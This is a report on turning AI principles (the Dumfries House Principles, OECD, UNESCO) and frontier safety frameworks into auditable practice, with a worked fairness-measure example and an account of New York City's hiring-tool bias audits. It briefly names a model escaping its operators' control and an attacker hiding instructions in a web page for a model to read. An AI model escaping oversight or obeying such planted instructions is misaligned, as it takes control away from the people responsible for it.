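# From AI principles to auditable practice, and the case for a shared international playbook

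## What AI principles and safety frameworks are

AI principles are general statements of what artificial intelligence should be like, such as fair, transparent or secure. Governments, companies, universities and international bodies have issued many of them, most since 2016. Safety frameworks are newer and narrower. In a safety framework, a developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if a test finds one. Principles in particular are hard to put into practice, because a sentence such as "AI should be safe" gives engineers little guidance on what to build and auditors little guidance on what to check.

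### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe, published the newest set of principles, the ten Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III had met AI leaders at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September, and Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks with the participants, as Constantin reported in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

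Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the headline wording of all ten "Machina Carta" rules. Four concern AI's purpose. They say that AI is an engine of human progress, that it must serve people and the environment, and that it can and should create fulfilling work and widen access to education. One calls for a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. Three concern control, and call for prudence at the frontier, accountable power, and human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". Another extends the whole list to the physical world. The last, which is closest to an engineer's daily work, is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design".

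Accounts differ on whether the companies have promised anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, followed the BBC in calling them signatories, but added that it was unclear whether the principles were binding. The Ditchley Foundation, in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), named the companies' people as contributors to the text, not as signatories, and wrote that the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". KBY Technologies, in *Dumfries House Principles*, relayed a third-hand report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support". Ditchley is the best source here because it ran the talks, and its wording fits the view that the companies supported the principles better than the view that they signed them. There is less doubt about enforcement. According to Thesis9,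 the principles carry no penalties and no body checks whether companies follow them.

Some participants see this as a strength. Demis Hassabis, the founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). The King, though, said in a speech that he hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026).

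An auditor who has to decide whether a chatbot is "safe, honest and transparent by design" must first interpret each term. For "safe", the auditor has to choose which harms count and how rare they must be, since a chatbot that never helps anyone build a weapon may still give bad medical advice. "Honest" could describe the company's advertising or the chatbot itself, in which case the auditor might ask it questions with known answers and count the falsehoods. "Transparent" leaves open what must be disclosed and to whom, and telling users that they are talking to a machine is very different from giving researchers the training data. "By design" is perhaps the most useful phrase, because it directs the auditor to records from the development work, where the auditor can at least check whether the safety tests came before the release. But the auditor chooses all of these interpretations, so two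 equally careful auditors could choose different ones and reach opposite findings.

The detail under the headline principles is sometimes more specific. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that each principle comes with a set of "practical implications". Under the accountability principle, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security. An auditor can check this by sampling decisions, looking for the route of appeal, and finding out whether the person hearing the appeal had the power to change the outcome. The auditor would still need to know which decisions count as the most consequential.

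American developers have accepted more concrete commitments. According to LaCasse, the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines under the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a set of promises from September 2026. The companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. It will be possible to check whether a company has a safety team by the deadline, but nobody yet knows what will happen to a company that doesn't.

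### Ethics guidelines

The Dumfries text belongs mostly to the tradition of ethics guidelines. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for British public servants, defines AI ethics as a set of values, principles and techniques that guide moral conduct in developing and using AI. The guide covers mostly unintended harms, which occur when people use a system in ways its makers never meant, or when the makers overlook a bias or a safety risk or fail to think through the effects on the people and communities concerned.

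Two international texts are central to this tradition, though neither is legally binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 after preparatory work by an expert group. They comprise five recommendations to governments and five values: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. In November 2021, all 193 states then in UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation is much longer and broader, with ten principles and policy chapters that cover the environment, gender, culture and education as well as data and health.

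Other governments have borrowed freely from the OECD. Scotland took the five values as its guide, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *The Principles for AI in Scotland*. The headings of Brazil's national strategy, listed among the foreign examples in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, match the OECD's almost word for word. New Zealand's are worded differently but cover much the same topics. Some of the agreement between countries is therefore copying, and a repeated heading does not always reflect an independent judgement.

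The best-known attempt to measure agreement among AI principles is a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), which gathered 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI and sorted their contents into eleven themes. Companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies wrote 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, while no African or South American country was represented in its own right. Five of the themes appeared in more than half of the documents.

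| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Terms that the survey counted under it, among others |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

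Jobin and colleagues called this a convergence, with good reason, but none of the eleven principles appeared in all 84 documents, and the meaning of each principle varied between documents. Among those who wanted more transparency, for instance, some wanted developers to disclose that they were using AI, while others wanted them to disclose the source code, the data, the system's limitations, or the money invested in it. Security was not a separate principle. They counted it as a form of doing no harm, alongside safety and bodily integrity, so the figure of 60 can't be used to tell how many documents called for secure systems.

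Two of the survey's smaller findings matter more for auditing. Thirteen of the documents did not specify an audience, and another 24 were addressed only to the issuer's own members or staff, but an auditor needs to know who was responsible for following a principle. The survey also found that proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. The survey dates from 2019, before UNESCO's Recommendation and before any safety framework, so the balance may have shifted since.

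### Safety frameworks

The second tradition began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and each developer wrote the rules for itself. The frameworks address rare but very large dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or escaping the control of the people running it. A framework typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop.

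Different groups developed ethics guidelines and safety frameworks, and each can miss harms the other was designed to catch. A hiring system that rejects qualified women would not cross any threshold in a safety framework, while a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might pass every fairness test. Safety frameworks are closer to practice because a model can be checked against a threshold that has a test attached. Ethics guidelines cover far more of AI's effects on people, but much less precisely. The Dumfries House Principles draw on both. Their call to share benefits fairly could have come from any of the documents in the 2019 survey, whereas "prudence at the frontier" and the Dumfries House guidelines' mention of "potential existential risks", quoted by ABC News, are the language of frontier developers.

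### From a principle to a consequence

Others have tried to put steps between a value and a practice. The British guide of 2019 asks a project team for a framework of ethical values, then a set of "actionable principles", then a governance framework based on processes. It leaves room for judgement about how much of this a project needs, since a spam filter raises fewer ethical problems than a model that identifies vulnerable children. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning has published nine principles, and with each one it gives the kind of failure at issue, a commitment that addresses the failure and the controls that carry out the commitment. Both schemes concentrate on the organisation doing the work. For an outsider to check that work, and for the check to matter, the chain has to be longer. It has six links:

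1. A principle is a general statement of what AI should be like, with no test attached.
2. A requirement is a statement specific enough that a given system either meets it or does not.
3. A control is a measure taken to meet a requirement, such as a test before release or a limit on access.
4. Evidence means the records, test results and observations that show whether a control exists and works.
5. An audit is a check of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a finding. It is independent when the auditor does not answer to the party under audit.
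6. A consequence is whatever follows from the finding: a repair, a fine, a lost contract, a delayed release.

In security, for example, the principle might be the one in Smart Dubai's *AI Principles* that AI systems will be "safe, secure and controllable by humans". One requirement based on it could be that nobody may copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without the approval of two people on a named list. The control is a lock on the servers that blocks any copy lacking both approvals. The evidence is a dated log of every request and a report from testers whom the developer has hired to attempt a theft. An outside auditor compares a sample of copies with the approvals, reads the testers' report and arrives at a finding, such as that four copies out of 200 went through with only one approval. As a consequence, the developer has a month to close the gap, or a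 regulator fines it, or a customer leaves.

The example is invented and deals with only one threat, the copying of model weights. It does nothing about an attacker who hides instructions in a web page for the model to read. The British government's 2023 principle of safety, security and robustness left regulators free to decide how to apply it. *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2023) describes measures they could take, including keeping AI secure throughout its life, assessing the likelihood of risks, and regularly testing how systems function and how well they resist attack. A regulator could follow any of these and end up with a requirement quite unlike the one about copying weights.

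Engineers have been fairly frank about how much of this work remains. Welcoming the Dumfries House Principles in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that "it is on us to turn these principles into responsible practice". He said this would require clear accountability at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring as the system changes, and the means to intervene when something goes wrong. His list covers controls, evidence and the assignment of duties, but not who checks the engineers or what consequences they would face for a bad result.

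### What "playbook" means

People in AI policy use the word "playbook" loosely for toolkits, codes of conduct and lists of minimum measures. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code for developers of advanced AI, for example, might be called a playbook. In this report, "international playbook" refers more strictly to a shared document that sets out which steps developers, auditors and regulators in several countries should take, with what evidence and by when.

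A playbook differs from a principle in that somebody can fail to follow it. A technical standard is a detailed specification agreed in a standards body, and it usually covers one piece of the work, such as how to manage access to sensitive files. A playbook would put such pieces in order and specify who carries out each. Unlike a law, a playbook can't compel or punish on its own, though a law or a contract may oblige a company to follow one. In the example of the stolen weights, the principle is that the weights should be secure, a standard would specify the access controls, and a law would set the fine. Under the playbook, the developer would run the theft test before release and give the log to the auditor by a certain date. The playbook would also specify when the developer should send the authorities an incident report, which is a notice that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious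 harm.

An international playbook also needs tools for working across frameworks and countries. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, so a developer can see where the same evidence will satisfy both. Mutual recognition goes further, with one country agreeing to accept tests or audits done under another's rules. Like a playbook, the American deadlines name steps and dates, but they are an arrangement between one government and a group of developers.

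No agreed international playbook was in force in early December 2026. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders of the G20 group of major economies to ratify a global AI agreement at their Manchester summit in November 2027. According to a Politico report that Thesis9 cites, he has warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

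## Why agreeing on a principle does not settle what to do

Getting from a principle to a requirement usually takes more than one step. Suppose a charity runs a chatbot for people in danger and has promised to respect their privacy. It might first decide that the chatbot should collect no more data than it needs, and then give its engineers a specific requirement, such as storing no IP addresses. The charity could have chosen differently at either step. If it had decided that privacy means asking for consent, the engineers would have built a consent form and kept the addresses.

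Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), argued that agreement on a principle does not justify the specific choices made in applying it. People who all endorse privacy have not endorsed either version of the chatbot, so each step needs its own justification. Fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can interpret them differently in good faith, and those interpretations lead to different requirements. Often nobody notices the disagreement until someone tries to apply the concept. He therefore warned against assuming that the documents Jobin and colleagues had surveyed showed a real consensus.

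### The comparison with medicine

Medicine also works from broad principles, and many AI guidelines closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argues that principles have influenced medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacked in 2019. Some of those conditions have since changed.

Doctors and patients share the aim of getting the patient well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent relationship with the people their systems affect. A company's main duty is to its shareholders, and the people affected may not even be its customers. Hospitals also have to watch their costs, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' welfare.

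This premise has held up well. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed people who work on AI systems used against human trafficking. One, who worked on commercial software for tracking supply-chain risks, said that most companies cared about the issue only under pressure from investors, and that "we still need to drive revenue first". But common aims might not be enough either, since the interviewees broadly shared the aim of fighting exploitation and still disagreed about what their systems should do.

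**Professional history.** Medicine worked out what makes a good doctor over centuries, often after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers came from many fields and had no comparable history, and the codes of the main computing societies were short and theoretical.

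This is partly a matter of time, and there has been some progress. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of AI practitioners published up to August 2025 and finds that work on responsible AI had become more routine and professional, although practitioners often still lacked training and support from their employers. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so the progress may not extend much beyond Western companies. To become a formal profession as Mittelstadt describes it, the field would also need licences and a disciplinary system.

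Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into conduct, including ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents. AI had many proposed methods in 2019, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

Many tools for trustworthy AI now exist. The OECD's catalogue of them had 938 entries when Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*. Tools for transparency were the most common, followed by those for fairness and robustness, while few dealt with digital security or with explaining a model's decisions. Training materials were the rarest type. The catalogue also included 24 trust marks, which certify systems that meet set criteria. These mostly covered testing and operation, with much less coverage of design and data collection, where many flaws begin.

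There is much less evidence that the tools work. Only two of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues used controlled experiments, though the review excluded tests that did not involve practitioners. People also still publish methods before testing them. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes gates at each stage of development, which a system can pass only if it meets thresholds for performance, legal compliance and environmental impact. Catapang set the criteria for success in advance, which is good scientific practice, but left the trial for later. A developer who adopts the gates today would therefore have no evidence that they help.

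**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can be sued and lose the right to practise. AI developers faced few such sanctions in 2019. Mittelstadt argued that this mattered, citing a meta-analysis which found that merely having a professional code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

This premise is now the most out of date. Mittelstadt thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term, but the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to Catapang's summary, the Act requires a conformity assessment, human oversight and detailed documentation for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. These duties fall on organisations, however, and in most countries individual AI engineers still have no professional licence that can be revoked. Even where the law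 requires human oversight, someone still has to decide how much is enough.

### Three sources of disagreement

People who endorse the same principle can disagree because they use a word differently, rank two principles differently, or have nobody with the authority to decide. The anti-trafficking interviews include an example of each.

Participants in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study understood "privacy" differently. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation, who might have "an abuser looking over their shoulder". The chatbot therefore had no accounts, recorded no internet addresses, reset after two hours of inactivity and had a button for leaving quickly. Another participant, who investigated trafficking on the dark web, took privacy to mean protecting the data already in hand, and was willing to exploit any data that might expose a crime. Both could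 sign a pledge to respect privacy, and each could pass an audit under their own definition. The remedy is to agree on a definition before the audit. "Fair" raises the same problem, because common mathematical measures of fairness can conflict.

A shared definition would not have settled the next disagreement, over how much privacy to give up to find victims. The dark-web investigator thought that protecting data at all costs was "kind of a hindrance to the cause". Another participant, who built tools for police and border agencies, agreed that linking personal data was useful but thought that identifying individuals made the system far riskier, and accepted less effective investigations in order to protect human rights. In a smaller case, a team considered whether its screening tool for workers should take photographs to help tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour,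 but the team decided that photographs put the workers at too much risk. In cases like these, somebody has to choose and give reasons, and may have to choose again when circumstances change. *Responsible AI* (2026) goes further and argues that it is a mistake to treat the tension between value and responsibility as something to optimise, because organisations have to keep managing it.

Sometimes nobody is in a position to choose. One participant, who was developing a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, concluded that responsible development required long involvement with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The fellowship that paid for the work provided no money, contacts or mandate for this, and the prototype was never finished. Others passed the decision on. A technology developer said the ethics of a tool were a matter for whoever applied it, and the dark-web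 investigator left the final decision to the courts. If everyone does this, the first person to consider the question may be a judge, long after the system has processed people's data. A researcher at an international organisation was in a stronger position, because their unit had a mandate to protect victims and so could refuse to share victims' information with the police.

### Whether "gap" is the right picture

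Researchers usually describe this as a gap between principles and practices that better tools might bridge. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) gives five explanations for the gap, including a divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools, and proposes a broad and flexible form of impact assessment to close it.

Ruster and Davis (2025) argue in *The Gaps that Never Were* that the metaphor of bridging a gap between principles and practices is part of the problem. It implies that the two are separate, that people move in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes. In fieldwork with three startups that had AI in their portfolios, they found none of this. The startups worked on principles and practices together, in no fixed order, and their values changed with time and circumstances. If that is typical, another toolkit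 is unlikely to help much.

Three startups are a small sample, though, and all three were revising their principles at the time. The old picture may fit a large company better, especially if its engineers have never read its principles. Cools (2025), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, interviewed 22 experts about transparency and explainability at the BBC and did find a gap.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel offer a more detailed alternative. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they held 14 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with technology developers, researchers, police, charity workers and people in business. They chose anti-trafficking because most people in the field are committed to a social purpose, so commercial motives alone can't easily explain its failures. They found that ethical concerns could be lost at four points.

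| Point | How the concern is lost | Example from the interviews | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it | An investigator had nothing to add when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling | Involve affected people in defining the problem |
| Judgement | Something else outweighs it, without a clear justification | Revenue came before harm to workers | Record the trade-off, who decided and why |
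| Action | People lack the means or authority to act, or leave it to others | A researcher regretted not finding better ways to involve survivors | Provide resources and authority, and assign responsibilities |
| Building and upkeep | The system includes only part of it, or nobody maintains the system | Tools fell out of use after staff left | Track what was included, changed or dropped, and fund the upkeep |

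The researchers relied on what people said about their own work. They did not interview survivors or watch anyone build a system, and they don't claim that their results apply to AI development in general. But their list is more useful to an auditor than simply calling the problem a "gap", because each item needs a different remedy. For example, ethics training might help the investigator who had not thought about profiling, but it would not help the tools that had lost their staff.

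An audit still needs fixed criteria. If an organisation's principles change as it learns, it has to date each version so that the auditor knows which one applied. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also point out that assessors can easily miss what a team deliberately left out. An auditor who inspects the screening tool will find no photographs. Without a record of the decision, they cannot tell whether the team rejected photographs to protect workers or never thought of them. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* suggests a further check. Every principle narrows when people put it into practice, so an auditor might ask how easily the narrowing can be reversed when outsiders complain.

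### Ethics washing

A less charitable explanation is that some organisations never meant to change. "Ethics washing" is the charge that a company uses ethical language to improve its reputation while behaving as before. Mittelstadt reported the view that many AI principles, particularly those sponsored by industry, were meant to delay regulation, and found it "difficult to dismiss". A developer can sign up to a vague code without changing what it does, and doing so can immediately make it look trustworthy.

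The problem predates AI. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) describes a study of America's 1,000 largest firms in the 1990s. Most had adopted ethics codes and policies, which cost little, but firms varied widely in how far they put them into practice, and many of the codes were largely symbolic.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, looked for signs of ethics washing in OpenAI's public language. They collected 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, grouped related words into 75 concepts (so "safe" and "safety" counted as one), and counted how often each concept appeared each year. They also searched 180 of the company's research publications for "ethics" and related words, and read the passages containing them.

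Only 16 of the OpenAI web articles, or 3.8%, used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it just once. In 2024, the peak year, the website mentioned ethics seven times, safety 687 times and risk 386 times. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new chief compliance officer, and used the word only in the officer's previous job title at Uber. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word in the text. The word was more common in the research publications, at 17%, and two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

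Wilfley and colleagues concluded that there was significant ethics washing, but their counts support a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI preferred to talk about safety and risk. Ethics washing normally involves a lot of talk about ethics, and OpenAI's website had very little. The counts also don't measure what its engineers did, and the researchers call for work that compares the company's statements with its technical practices. Counting words can also mislead, as with "policy", which peaked in 2017 because in machine learning it can mean the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

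Part of the pattern may come from a division within the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe persistent tensions between AI safety and AI ethics, which influence which risks companies prioritize. OpenAI mostly uses the vocabulary of AI safety. A company that has promised only safety has not clearly promised fairness, so critics will find it harder to hold the company accountable for unfairness.

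The usual reply to the charge of ethics washing is that even insincere principles can be useful, because critics can quote them back at the company. Mittelstadt partly agrees, granting that principles help focus public debate and that fear for its reputation may push a company to act, but only while the public is paying attention.

New York City's experience partly supports the reply. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, the city published an AI plan in October 2023 that promised accountability, fairness and transparency. By early 2024, critics were faulting the city because its chatbot was giving small businesses misleading advice. They could point to the city's own promises, although bad advice from an official chatbot would probably have caused trouble anyway. The plan also created the post of algorithm management and policy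 officer to oversee the principles. Anyone could check whether the city had filled that post, even if people disagreed about whether it had been "accountable".

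## Turning fairness into a test

To check whether a hiring tool is fair, an auditor must first choose what to measure. Statisticians have proposed several measures of fairness, and a single tool can do well on some and badly on others.

### One tool, five measures

When a tool screens job applicants, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Federal agencies in the United States have generally treated an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

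Three other measures depend on who is actually qualified. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Selected | 50 | 20 |
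| Selected and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

The impact ratio for group B is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.40, which is half the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.80. Yet qualified applicants in both groups have an 80% chance of being selected, and selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified in either group. An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B.

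The measures disagree because half of group A is qualified and only a fifth of group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that connects them:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, p is the share of the group that is qualified, and PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision. The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the tool selects TPR × pN of them. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects (1−PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which at 80% precision means one for every four. It therefore selects TPR × pN × (1−PPV)/PPV unqualified people in total. Dividing that by (1−p)N, the number of unqualified people in the group, gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B.

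The low impact ratio has the same cause. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR/PPV, where p is the share qualified, so when two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the impact ratio is the ratio of their qualified shares, here 20% to 50%, or 0.4. The employer could raise it to 0.8 by selecting 40 people from group B, but only 20 people in that group are qualified, so precision there could be no higher than 50%. Or it could select only 25 people from group A and turn away at least half of that group's qualified applicants.

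### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

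The data supported both. In ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when these base rates differ, a tool with equal precision in both groups can't also have the same true and false positive rates for both. Raising the cut-off for "high-risk" from 4 to 7 on the ten-point scale, as some critics of ProPublica suggested, did not remove the imbalance.

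Kleinberg and colleagues had reached a related result in 2016, for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated if a 7, for example, implies the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. As Chouldechova summarises the result, a calibrated score can't also have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups.

These conflicts disappear if the groups have equal base rates or if the tool makes no mistakes, and they are small when the base rates are close. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, and precision and the true positive rate stayed at 80%, the false positive rates would be 20% for group A and about 16% for group B, and the impact ratio would be 0.90. Few auditors would object to those differences. Under the proofs, a tool can still do well on a measure chosen in advance, but an auditor who is free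 to choose the measure afterwards can often decide whether the tool passes.

One reply is that the choice should depend on the harm at stake. Chouldechova worked this out for a simple sentencing policy in which defendants rated high-risk get the longest sentence allowed and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences is the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the sentences are one year and three years, and the false positive rates are 20% and 40%, such people in the group with the higher rate would serve almost five months more on average. If a high score brings extra help instead of a penalty, the people harmed are those the tool misses, and the true positive rate matters more.

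In hiring, a qualified applicant whom the tool rejected would care about the true positive rate, while a city worried that software was shutting whole groups out of work would look at the impact ratio. Somebody still has to decide whose harm comes first. The auditor may also lack the data for the preferred measure. An employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it often can't calculate true or false positive rates. Deciding who counts as "qualified" is also a judgement, and may rest on ratings from past managers who were unfair. The impact ratio, by contrast, needs only each applicant's group and result.

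### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City chose the impact ratio. It enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021, and the law took effect on 5 July 2023 after two rounds of public comment and two delays. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers automated employment decision tools, programs that score, rank or sort candidates for hiring or promotion.

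The law is based on the principle that such tools should not discriminate by race or sex. To put this into practice, it requires an employer that uses a covered tool to have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it is using the tool. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

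The law requires employers to measure and disclose their tools' impact ratios but sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 can comply in full by publishing that figure. Lawmakers relied on job seekers to avoid biased tools and on employers to fear a discrimination case. Employers may now be less afraid of a case, at least from federal agencies. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results whether or not anyone intended them. According to the memo, such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

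The median also poorly reflects how employers use scores. Suppose a company interviews only the top tenth of its applicants. Its tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median but almost no women in the top tenth, and the published impact ratio would still be a perfect 1.

### What the published audits contained

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked their findings. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

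The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one be covered, and each company decides for itself whether it is. A company that has posted nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have had an audit done and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

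Twenty-six employers replied to a follow-up, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. The law firm Fisher Phillips says in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* that employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant part in the decision.

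The results that employers published looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many and perhaps most tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits employers' incentives, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the theoretical maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

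Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share is much higher than nine ratios in 386, partly because it counts audits rather than ratios. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single one below 0.8 puts it in the 53%.

Missing information makes many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8, but the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.4. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.4. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the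 worst case. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The data often came from outside the employer's own hiring. Auditors may pool applicants from several companies that use the same tool, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. Some generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so those audits did not test the tool. The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that auditors omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

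The rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors may drop data from particular periods as long as they disclose the choice. Their calculations varied too. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law prescribes. Auditors have noticed some of these problems themselves. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to run the audits, list the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself among the matters that need attention.

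### How the city enforced the law

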